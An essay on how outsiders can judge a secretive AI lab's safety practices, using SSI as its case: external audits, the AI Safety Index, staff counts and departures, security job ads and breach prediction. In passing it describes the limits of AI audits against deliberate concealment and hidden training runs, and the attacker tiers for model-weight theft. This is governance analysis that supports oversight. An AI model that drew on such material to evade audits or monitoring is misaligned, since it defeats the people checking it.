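A lab that wants to prove it is careful may gain little from the effort. Careful testing takes money and time, and a less careful competitor can make the same public claims without doing the testing. If customers can't tell the two apart, they have no reason to pay the careful lab more, and competition favours the cheaper approach. Economists call this adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would help by letting customers, insurers and governments reward companies whose claims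 prove true.

Staff time and the risk of letting outsiders see secret research probably deter a well-funded lab from an audit more than the price does. The lightest audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, and the next level $1 million or more, though these estimates are quite uncertain. SSI has raised about $8 billion, so a $600,000 audit would take less than 0.01% of its funding.

SSI accepted that risk when it let Nvidia see its research in return for money and chips. The public has nothing comparable to offer. SSI has no customers who could refuse to buy until they saw test results, so apart from governments, its investors are in the best position to demand proof. Those investors may care more about whether the research works than about who can halt it.

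### Grading labs from the outside

The most ambitious attempt to assess safety practices from outside is the AI Safety Index, published about twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute says it wants to make companies' practices visible and comparable so that their reputations will suffer if they fall short. The Index is thus partly an attempt to reward companies for proving that their practices are safe, which the market does not do.

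For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. They read public documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey on subjects that companies disclose little about. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

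The staff then sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to information sharing. Seven independent experts graded the companies, each working on the domains they knew best, and could decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains into an overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F.

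Evidence about safety practices comes mainly from the companies, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish "between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". It can't independently verify the companies' claims, so it assumes that their official reports are truthful. It also chose indicators for which it could find meaningful evidence, so it leaves out important practices such as the protection of model weights. It warns that this approach may undervalue safety culture, the everyday attitudes that influence whether employees report problems.

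No company has a higher grade for information sharing than a company ranked above it overall. Anthropic has a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and everyone else a D or D-. This is partly arithmetic, since information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score. Companies with good practices may also be more willing to describe them. But the same pattern would appear if some low-ranked companies did decent work and never mentioned it, because reviewers can't give credit for work they haven't seen.

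Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance and accountability, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies, which could mean employees have nothing to complain about or are afraid to complain.

SSI received no grade. The institute mainly selects companies that have deployed the most capable models available, or that did so in the past and still develop and deploy new ones. To find them, it consulted a ranking from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models, and also considered whether each region was represented. A lab that has deployed nothing can't appear in Arena's ranking, no matter how powerful its internal models are or how well it guards them.

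The rule is sensible given the evidence available to the institute. Nine of the 37 indicators concern current harms, and most of these require a model that people outside the company can use. If the institute had included SSI, reviewers would have had almost nothing to read and might well have given it an F. In risk assessment, they gave F grades to four companies that offered little or nothing of substance to assess. An F for SSI would have looked like a finding about its safety practices, when it mostly reflected how little the company had disclosed.

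Brundage and colleagues avoid this gap by defining frontier AI according to ability, whether or not the public can use it. A model qualifies if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, and they would have auditors examine internal deployment as well as products. But someone has to run those tests on an unreleased model, so a lab that releases nothing still largely controls whether anyone knows its models qualify.

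### How much of the silence is a choice

A critic could object that the lack of outside evidence is less inevitable than this account suggests, since several labs disclose a great deal about their safety work. Anthropic publishes a description of how its models should behave, and it let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems. If these companies can disclose this much, a company that discloses nothing has presumably chosen not to.

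The objection is right about many of the basic facts, which the public doesn't know because SSI hasn't disclosed them. SSI could publish the share of its chips used for safety research, name the person who can stop a training run and list the kinds of danger it tests for. Doing so would reveal few secrets and require no new technology.

A lab can keep its safety work secret by not disclosing it, but it has less control over what outsiders learn about its computing power, because suppliers and officials keep their own records of it. Even if every lab were equally open, outsiders would learn more about labs' computing power than about their safety work.

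Voluntary safety disclosures are also easier to fake than claims about computing capacity. Outsiders can check whether a lab has a gigawatt of capacity by counting its cooling units, as Epoch AI did with Colossus 2, but there may be no outside evidence to contradict a lab that falsely claims to have tested a model thoroughly for six weeks. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from how the companies behaved commercially and what they supported in legislation, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to practice.

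A lab could answer this by letting auditors in. How much they could then establish depends on how long they stay and what they may examine. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; deliberate concealment |
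| AAL-2 | Months | Sloppy work and selective reporting in the areas they examine | Undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs | Sophisticated deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

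The lowest level, AAL-1, has a serious weakness because auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, and paperwork can be wrong even when nobody meant to deceive them. The CSB found that staff at Texas City routinely ticked off safety requirements they hadn't met, so an auditor who read only the completed forms would have been reassured.

When Brundage and colleagues published their proposal in January 2026, a few reviews had already reached AAL-1, including METR's work with Anthropic. The group expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. The two higher levels were not yet feasible, and the group thought either would take until at least 2027 and require heavy investment in the methods.

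Some of the facts that outsiders lack would be harder for a lab to supply than others. A lab could publish its stopping rule immediately. It could show auditors the details of its security and its most dangerous test results, but it has good reason not to make them public. It would struggle to prove to a determined sceptic that it has no hidden training run, even if it gave full access, because the tools for checking aren't ready.

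It is even harder to establish whether alignment work has succeeded. Even at AAL-3, with full access to a lab's models and records, auditors could miss undiscovered weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques, and so could the lab's own researchers. If SSI explained how it measures whether safety is "ahead" of capability, auditors could check that it applies the measure honestly. They would still have to ask whether it is the right measure, as BP's managers should have asked about their injury rate.

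## What safety hires and departures show

A lab can hide its safety tests much more easily than it can hide the careers of the people who run them. If many of its researchers have worked on safety before, the lab probably does more safety work than one where nobody has. If those researchers begin to leave, something may have gone wrong at the lab.

To turn this idea into an estimate, an outsider would list the lab's known staff, classify each person's past work, calculate the share who have worked on safety, and track arrivals and departures. Each step introduces errors, and for SSI these are too large for the estimate to be informative.

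### From a list of names to a safety share

LLMpeople's *Anthropic*, a page on an anonymous website, names 134 of the company's researchers and counts the technical reports each has worked on. Reports are a good place to start because the lab itself names the contributors. But a list based on them leaves out people whose work doesn't lead to a report, such as an engineer who controls access to the model weights.

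LinkedIn fills some of the gaps, though fewer at a secretive company like SSI. Job titles often don't reveal who works on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both call many of their technical employees "member of technical staff", whether those employees make models more capable or test them for deception.

The next step is to classify what these people have written. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes a method for doing this with thousands of papers at once. The researchers drew up 114 keywords typical of AI safety and 102 typical of AI ethics, kept the papers that matched at least one, and had a language model check whether each paper really belonged. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then scored each paper:

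safety score = safety keyword matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with six safety matches and two ethics matches would score 0.75. The researchers found 2,874 papers with a score of 1, which they called pure safety papers. They classified each author by combining the scores of that author's papers.

This score works for comparing safety with ethics, but it would mislead anyone who used it to assess a lab's staff, because the filter excludes papers on neither subject. A researcher with one paper on alignment and fifty on making models faster could score 1, the same as someone who has worked only on alignment. To assess a lab, an outsider would have to include the capability papers and calculate what share of each person's work concerns safety.

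A fraction is also fairer than a yes or no to capability researchers who do some alignment work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits each institution with its share of a paper's authors. An outsider could similarly count somebody with three safety papers out of ten as 0.3 of a safety researcher. The result would still depend on what counts as safety. The study found 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability" among 9,439 on generative AI, or about 12%, but that category covers research on a model's whole life cycle, before and after deployment. Papers are also a biased sample of researchers' work, since labs publish safety findings more readily than methods for making models more capable.

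Classifying people by employer, without reading their work, would overcount safety researchers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gathers safety papers partly by affiliation, using a list of organisations that includes Anthropic, Google Research and Meta as well as small safety nonprofits such as Redwood Research. This may be a reasonable way to avoid missing papers when mapping a field, but a staff count based on the same list would include anyone who had ever published at Meta.

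People also change fields. John Schulman led alignment work at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. FutureSearch describes him as a co-founder and research lead at OpenAI, which is also accurate but wouldn't suggest a safety record. Readers can't tell from either description how he divides his time today.

### How little this reveals about SSI

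Sutskever is the best-known person at SSI and one of the hardest to classify, because his papers are overwhelmingly about capabilities but his last big project at OpenAI was about safety. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that he co-created AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped lay the foundations of today's AI, and later headed OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people.

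Daniel Levy also came from OpenAI, where he worked on optimisation, the mathematics of training models. Most people sorting hires into safety and capabilities would count him under capabilities, although SSI might reply that it doesn't divide its work that way. Daniel Gross, the third founder, has left.

FutureSearch tries to count the senior people each new lab has taken from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its starting figures are two at SSI (Sutskever and Levy) and five to nine at Thinking Machines. These figures count people by seniority, so even a perfect count would not show how many had worked on safety.

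A little arithmetic shows how much the missing people matter. If a lab has N employees, and an outsider has classified c of them and found s with a safety record, then:

lowest possible share = s ÷ N

highest possible share = (s + N − c) ÷ N

SSI has about 50 employees. An outsider who classified only the two remaining founders, and counted only Sutskever as a safety researcher, could conclude that between 2% and 98% of the staff work on safety. Classifying all 33 people who listed SSI on LinkedIn in July 2026 would narrow the range to 34 percentage points, if the outsider made no mistakes. It would be risky to assume that the other 17 or so do a similar mix of work, because security staff in particular have a reason to keep their employer off LinkedIn.

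### Asking the labs, and counting anyway

Labs know roughly how many of their people work on safety, so the simplest way to find out is to ask them. In its survey for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name their technical safety teams, describe what each one does, and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers. It asked them to count each person once, under their main team.

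Z.ai gave the only headcount, "10+", for its Safety Center, which works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, Anthropic listed four areas of work "and more", and Meta named two teams.

Google DeepMind's answer appears blank, though this may be an error in the table. In the row above, an answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also appears in OpenAI's column. The headcount answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are probably in the right columns, because each mentions that company's leaders, web pages or teams.

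The other four companies in the Index didn't answer the survey, so only one of the nine gave a number, and that number was a minimum. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, one of the four that didn't answer.

In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate of the number of people focused on making AI safe, and wrote that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, gives her total as about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It places about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

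If these figures are right, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together have about 170 safety staff, fewer than OpenAI alone. That would be surprising given Anthropic's origins and reputation, and it is more likely that the count defined safety staff differently at different companies. Mentat points out that the column's method is undisclosed and that alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety (policing misuse by customers) are different jobs. Counts based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research are lower still, at no more than a few dozen technical safety researchers at any one lab in 2025, partly because they included only people who do such research full-time.

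The percentage can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Mentat mentions a report, published three days after the column, that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce during the year. If it did so and kept its safety staff at 200, their share would fall by almost half. These counts support the claim that full-time safety staff are a small minority at the big labs, but they are too rough to rank the labs, except perhaps to put xAI last of the four.

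### Why a hire is better evidence than a promise

Economists call an action a costly signal if it requires enough sacrifice that people without the quality it signals would seldom take it. SSI's statement that safety remains ahead of capability is not a costly signal, because a careless lab could publish the same sentence without giving anything up.

To hire an experienced safety researcher, a lab has to pay a salary, provide chips for experiments, and let a potential critic see its work. The researcher gives up another job, and a scandal at the lab would damage their reputation. They can question future colleagues before accepting, and turn the job down if they dislike the answers. A hire therefore reflects a judgment by somebody who probably knew more about the lab than the public does.

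Still, the money means little to a well-funded company. If SSI paid a researcher $10 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of what it has raised. The hire may also help the company recruit others. Fortune (2024) reported that a reputation for safety helps AI companies attract staff, and that Anthropic had benefited most. Engineers who fear being blamed for a harmful system may avoid a company they consider reckless, so even a lab with no interest in safety has a reason to recruit a few famous safety researchers. Twenty hires unknown outside the field would be stronger evidence of a real interest in safety, because they would do little for the company's image.

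Even a hire made for the best reasons leaves most of the important questions about a lab's safety practices unanswered. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, where he led research on how dangerous advanced AI might be. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) also discusses whether people focused on safety should work at companies like Anthropic. He showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself.

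His move is strong evidence that Anthropic has acquired expertise, and fair evidence that it intends to use that expertise. But an outsider can't tell from the announcement whether anyone has to take his advice, how much computing power his work will get, or whether that work will make Claude safer.

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that impressive staff can be an unreliable sign of a lab's commitment to safety. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, and the team was to receive the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had pledged. To an outsider in 2023, these looked like strong signs of commitment, but OpenAI disbanded the team within a year.

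### Reading the exits

Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved their team. Schulman followed in August, and Lilian Weng, another leader of its safety work, in November. Together, these departures were much better evidence of trouble than any one of them alone, because several senior people had left the same part of the company within about six months. Leike and Schulman went to a competitor to continue working on alignment, so they can't simply have tired of the subject.

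The individual cases were less clear. Sutskever had just lost a fight over who should run the company, which would have made it hard to stay whatever he thought of its safety work. Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities in public, but an outsider with only the names and dates could not have told whether the dispute was about computing power, a particular model or the people in charge.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a single week in February. In July, OpenAI announced another exit. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) uses "safety chief" in its headline, but the article describes one of the company's top safety and policy executives. An outsider counting departures would have to decide whether to record this one under safety, policy or both.

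Most people who leave a company do so for ordinary reasons, such as better pay, a plan to start their own company, dislike of their manager or exhaustion. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in July, and executives often change jobs around such events. According to figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire, published in Fortune (2025), Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. If OpenAI's safety staff left at the same rate as its other employees, a team of 30 recent hires would have lost about ten people even without any dispute over safety.

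SignalFire also found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Some of those who moved may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but the figures cover engineers in general and don't show why they moved. Rivals were offering enormous pay at the time, so some may have moved for the money.

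A tally of safety staff would not have included the best-known departure of 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His post had 159 million views by the time *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) was published. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. That work is close to the core of capability research. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), he left because he worried that AI could cause human extinction.

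Somebody who gives up such a job out of fear that AI could end humanity is almost certainly sincere. But that fear applies to every frontier lab, so it is weak evidence about how well Anthropic in particular tests or guards its models. Anthropic may also attract more people with this fear than its competitors do, so more of them could leave. A lab with only two or three safety researchers cannot produce a long list of safety resignations. Departures are most informative when they are frequent for the size of the team, when people leave together, and when the people who leave continue the same work elsewhere.

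### Why a small lab may have no visible departures

Suppose that SSI has five safety researchers, a tenth of its staff, and that each has a 20% chance of leaving over two years, as at Anthropic. The chance that all five stay is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If a serious dispute over safety doubled each person's chance of leaving to 40%, that chance would fall to 0.6⁵, or 8%. Knowing for certain that nobody had left would therefore be a decent reason to think the researchers were content.

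Outsiders hear of only some departures. If they hear of half, the chance that they hear of none is 59% at the contented lab and 33% at the troubled one, so hearing of none favours the contented lab by less than two to one. At a lab with 200 safety staff and the same rates, about 40 people would leave in ordinary times, so complete silence would mean that something was suppressing the news. The calculation assumes that people decide independently. Five friends on a team probably wouldn't, and a dispute might lead all of them to resign or none.

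Confidentiality can lower the chance of hearing about a departure much further. Some AI companies use noncompete agreements, which stop people from joining a rival for a time, or garden leave, during which departing employees stay on the payroll without working. FutureSearch lowers its forecasts of senior hires at new labs partly because of garden leave. An outsider who relies on new job announcements may learn of an exit months late.

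Other agreements limit what people may say after they leave. The Future of Life Institute faulted Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. In a lab of 50 people, even an anonymous complaint could be easy to trace to its author, so a former employee who has signed nothing might still keep quiet.

Gross's departure from SSI became public because he was its chief executive and Meta wanted to hire him. If a little-known researcher had resigned because the lab had ignored a failed safety test, the only public sign might have been a new job on a LinkedIn profile that had never mentioned SSI.

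## What security jobs and other outside signs reveal

A lab that needs security staff may have to advertise for them, and its advertisements usually describe what the new employee will guard. Outsiders can also look for signs the lab didn't choose to publish, such as a badly configured server or an employee's password in a batch of stolen ones. These signs are the best evidence that a lab's security is partly visible from outside. Outsiders can use them to spot carelessness fairly well, but can hardly use them to tell an extremely well-guarded lab from an ordinary careful one.

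### What a lab has to guard

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, proposed five security levels for protecting weights. Each level corresponds to the attackers that a lab should be able to stop:

- Security Level 1 (SL1): amateurs.
- SL2: professional criminals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and dishonest employees.
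- SL4: most routine operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, such as the intelligence agencies of major powers.
- SL5: most of the operations to which those same organisations give top priority.

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company that Lahav runs, counts 38 distinct attack methods in the report. A thief needs only one of them to work, so an outsider who learns that a lab has excellent encryption still doesn't know its security level.

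RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgments, correct the formatting and extend an appendix. The top level, SL5, is still partly an aspiration. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to define it as a standard for AI data centres, and describes it only as a level that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable attackers.

A lab also has to guard its ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 attack methods and proposes five further levels, one for each class of attacker. A lab can keep its weights on a few machines and watch them closely, but its ideas are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone can reveal one in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible.

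This may matter more to SSI than to most labs. If Sutskever is right that the next advance will come from a new idea, a thief might learn more from a conversation with one of his researchers than from a copy of the weights. An outsider who knew everything about SSI's server security would still know little about that risk.

### Reading a job advertisement

OpenAI advertised for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* to help detect threats from its own staff. Such an engineer might look for an employee who suddenly downloads files unrelated to their work. An outsider can infer from the advertisement that OpenAI has at least decided its employees are a risk worth monitoring, and a lab has to deal with that risk to reach SL3.

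Other job postings suggest other measures. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Host Assurance* works on a team that aims to make the company's physical servers trustworthy, whoever supplies them. An attacker who tampers with a server before it arrives can get around the software that later runs on it. OpenAI also wanted an engineer on its infrastructure security team to help protect everything from firmware (the software built into hardware) to the "access pathways" for model weights.

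All of this is more specific than a typical public statement about security. But a job advertisement describes work that a company wants done, often work that nobody there is doing yet. OpenAI advertised for a *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* to "define and deliver" the physical security technology for its data centres and to set standards for it. This wording could mean that OpenAI already had good guards and cameras at each site and wanted a common design as it expanded, or that it had serious gaps.

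The gap is easier to see at a young company. Physical Superintelligence, a startup that still operates largely in secret, advertised for someone to build its security function and be its "single technical security voice". This strongly suggests it had no senior security engineer at the time. The advertisement therefore counts more against the company's security than for it, although a company that has noticed the gap is in a better position than one that hasn't.

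Outsiders also rarely learn what happened after a job was advertised. A copy of OpenAI's insider-threat advertisement on an investor's job board is marked as no longer accepting applications. OpenAI may have hired someone, cut the budget or rewritten the role. Even if it did hire someone, the advertisement can't show whether that person is allowed to look at the chief executive's downloads.

Job titles can also be misleading. The description of xAI's *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Security)* job is mostly about making AI systems more robust and reducing the risks they pose, though the title suggests protecting xAI's models from theft. Someone counting model-protection jobs by searching advertisements for "security" would wrongly include it.

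### SSI's empty job boards

Outsiders have no security job advertisement from SSI to interpret. Its front page has an "Apply" link but lists no roles. Extern, a careers site, found no open positions on SSI's own job board in July 2026, and the board that the investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) runs for its portfolio companies listed no SSI jobs in September. No older security advertisement from SSI has been found either.

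One web page, ResumeGeni's *Safe Superintelligence*, does list 18 jobs at SSI, including assistant controller, account manager and technical specialist for a product called FME Flow. FME is data software from the Canadian company Safe Software, so the site has almost certainly confused the two companies. An automated count of these listings would have attributed a customer success department to SSI, which has no customers.

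Small size alone doesn't explain the lack of advertisements, since Magic, another young lab, has advertised for a security engineer to protect its infrastructure and work closely with its alignment team. Extern reports that SSI relies on approaching top researchers directly and only occasionally advertises vacancies. A company that recruits this way could have five first-rate security engineers without ever advertising for one, but it could also have none, or leave much of the work to whoever runs the data centres it uses. The lack of advertisements is about equally likely in each case, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of SSI's security.

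### Whether a breach changes hiring

If a company's job advertisements reflect what it thinks of its own security, it should advertise more security jobs soon after hackers steal its data. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* by matching about 200 million American job postings from 2010 to 2020 with public records of data breaches. Their sample had 1,435 organisations that suffered a breach and 87,628 that did not.

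The researchers compared the change in each breached firm's job postings after the breach with the change over the same period at firms without one. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect all firms, such as a general boom in security hiring. They found that a breach made a firm about two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in a given month, with the strongest effect three months after the announcement. Thefts or losses of physical records had no such effect, which makes it more credible that the firms were reacting to the hacking.

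Security job advertisements are therefore a real but weak sign of a breach. Suppose a firm normally advertises a security job in 20% of months and a breach raises that to 22%. An outsider who sees an advertisement should then think a recent breach only about 10% more likely than before. After a breach, firms also became about two percentage points more likely to advertise for lawyers and public relations staff. The researchers later estimated that firms spent an average of about $62,000 a year more on wages for all three groups combined, less than the cost of one experienced security engineer.

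The security jobs were mostly for people who analyse systems and administer databases and networks. Bana and colleagues take this as a sign that firms were trying to detect and understand threats more than to prevent them. When a breach attracted a lot of news coverage and online searches, firms shifted further towards security hires and away from lawyers and publicists.

Ranking labs by how many security jobs they advertise would mostly rank them by size. In the raw numbers, firms that suffered a breach posted an average of 3.2 security jobs a month, and other firms 0.3. But the breached firms were also much larger, with 129 postings of all kinds a month compared with fewer than 11. Security jobs made up between 2% and 3% of postings in both groups. OpenAI, as the larger lab, would rank above SSI even if SSI's weights were far more secure.

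Postings also show only what a firm intends. They don't show whether it fills the jobs, and they miss work that it gives to an outside security company. The breach records have gaps too, because they come largely from laws that make organisations report the loss of personal data. Bana and colleagues note that most breaches go undetected or unreported, especially when they don't involve customers' data. Model weights contain no customer data, and SSI has no customers, so a theft of its weights could easily stay out of the breach records. Without publicity, the company would feel less of the pressure that pushed other firms to hire security staff.

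### Certificates and stolen passwords

Many business customers want proof of a supplier's security before they buy. The usual proofs are a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls, and a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Physical Superintelligence mentions both in its job advertisement. In another AI company's advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*, the same person's tasks include preparing for a SOC 2 audit, protecting model weights, answering security questionnaires and helping win large customers.

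A certificate is better evidence than a job advertisement because an outside auditor has examined measures that already exist. It shows that the company has rules in writing and can produce records of following them. But neither audit tests those measures against a determined intelligence agency, so a certificate can't show that a lab has reached SL4 or SL5. Companies also seek certificates mainly to help sales. SSI has no customers, so it could guard its weights extremely well and never apply for one.

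Stolen passwords are a different sort of evidence because no company wants to publish them. Criminals trade large collections of usernames and passwords, and security companies search these for their clients' email addresses. An SSI address in one of them would show that an employee's password had leaked, perhaps because the employee had reused it on a shopping site that was later hacked. It wouldn't show whether SSI also requires a physical key to log in or whether the password still worked, and trying the password to find out would be a crime.

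Many recent leaks from one lab would be a bad sign. The absence of leaks would mean much less at a company of 50 people, because a group that small might avoid them by luck.

### Predicting breaches from outside

The strongest evidence that outsiders can measure security comes from internet-facing faults. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues showed that they could predict many cyber incidents without help from the affected organisations.

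They began with scans of the whole internet from the first half of 2013, which revealed five kinds of misconfiguration. For example, some mail servers forwarded messages for anybody, which made them useful to spammers. Some websites had HTTPS certificates that browsers had no reason to trust. These certificates are files that prove a site's identity to a browser, and are unrelated to the audit certificates above. The researchers calculated what share of each organisation's systems had each fault.

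They then consulted 11 blacklists of internet addresses that had sent spam, hosted phishing or malware, or scanned other networks for weaknesses. For each organisation, they counted the blacklisted addresses every day for 60 days. They also measured how long periods with many blacklisted addresses lasted and how often they recurred, and added the size of the organisation's network. This produced 258 numbers per organisation.

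Liu and colleagues took their outcome data from more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents between August 2013 and December 2014. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees, to separate the victims from randomly chosen networks with no reported incident. It gave each organisation a risk score between 0 and 1. The training used roughly the earlier half of the incidents, and the researchers then tested the program on the later half, which it hadn't seen.

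In the test, the program flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and 10% of those that didn't. It did about as well when the incident was up to a year away as when it was within a month. With a cut-off score of 0.85, it would have flagged Sony Pictures, eBay and Home Depot, which all had major breaches in 2014. Target scored 0.84, just below the cut-off. For the JP Morgan Chase breach, Online Tech, a hosting company the bank used, had the high score.

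When the researchers tested each group of measurements separately, how long the bad spells lasted and how often they returned predicted incidents best, and the five misconfigurations predicted them worst. The misconfigurations still added a lot when combined with the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and processes change more slowly than the threats it faces. An outsider who watches how quickly an organisation cleans up its network is therefore observing a habit of its staff, and such habits are a large part of security discipline.

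Security discipline is a safety practice that can leave external traces even if the lab discloses nothing and has no accident. When staff must maintain machines that the public can reach, anyone with a scanner can observe the results.

But all of these measurements count visible mistakes, and an ordinary careful company can have none. A lab at SL2 and a lab at SL5 might both get a perfect score, though only the SL5 lab could keep out an intelligence agency. The measures that separate them, such as checks on employees and tight control over who can copy the weights, aren't visible from the internet.

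Most of the incidents in the study were also of a simpler kind, and a large share were attacks on web applications, defaced websites and attempts to knock a site offline. The researchers excluded physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, and they write that their method isn't designed for highly targeted attacks. An attempt to steal the weights of one particular model would be a highly targeted attack.

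A clean result would still be decent evidence that a lab won't soon have an ordinary breach, because 90% of organisations that escaped an incident got a clean result, against 10% of those that suffered one. A bad result is harder to interpret for a single organisation. The researchers divided the internet into about 2.9 million networks. If the program flagged 10% of them and there were a thousand victims, only about 900 of the roughly 290,000 alarms would be correct. Such a score is therefore more useful to an insurer setting prices for thousands of clients than to somebody asking whether one particular lab is safe.

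A small lab's network is hard even to measure. When hackers defaced the website of the city of Mansfield, Ohio, Liu and colleagues found that the site's address belonged to the cloud company Linode, so they had to measure Linode's whole network, including its other customers. The same problem would probably arise with a company of 50 people that rents most of its computers. An outsider who tried to score SSI might end up scoring its cloud provider instead. The program is also more than ten years old and might not be as accurate on today's networks.

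### What companies disclose about guarding weights

Outsiders could skip the scans if companies described their security. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies, not including SSI, promised the White House to protect unreleased model weights, as one of eight voluntary commitments on AI. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how much public evidence the companies had given that they were keeping their commitments.

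The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and journalism. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Weight security had three indicators: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to people who need it. It had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, but the paper gives two figures for that average. The abstract gives 17%, with 11 companies at zero, and the table of scores gives 23%, with ten at zero. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which has all three points in the table but is listed among the companies at zero in the introduction.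 Together, the companies have 11 of 48 possible points if Palantir's three count, and 8 if they don't.

Both figures are low, but they partly measure disclosure, as do many grades in the AI Safety Index. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Wang and colleagues also note that some of the 16 companies develop few models of their own, so the commitment fits them poorly. Full disclosure of how a company protects its model weights could also help someone steal them.

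That last excuse is only partly convincing. At least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators. Others could probably have published as much at little risk, since a thief gains little from learning that a lab has an insider-threat programme.

OpenAI's result shows that job advertisements can add to the evidence from formal disclosures. The company got no point for insider-threat detection, yet it has advertised for an engineer to work on it. The advertisement is undated, may be newer than the study, and shows a plan at most, but that is still more than the researchers had found in OpenAI's formal disclosures.

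The companies also promised to offer bounties for faults, and did little better on that, averaging 34%. Four companies had set up a bounty, contest or prize for flaws in their AI systems, seven had included AI in an existing bounty programme, and half of the 16 had done neither. This is more surprising than the silence about weights, because a company normally publicises a bounty so that people will look for faults, though Anthropic's was by invitation only. A lab with a popular chatbot and no visible bounty quite likely has none. SSI has no product for outsiders to test, so its lack of a public bounty is unsurprising.

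By 2026 there was still too little evidence to compare labs generally on how well they protect their model weights. The Future of Life Institute writes in its Summer 2026 Index that it cannot assess what companies invest in cybersecurity to protect their weights, because they rarely disclose it. It instead assesses how companies evaluate the cybersecurity risks their models create. A lab could do well on that measure by thoroughly testing whether its model can hack into computers, even if it took much less care to secure its own systems.

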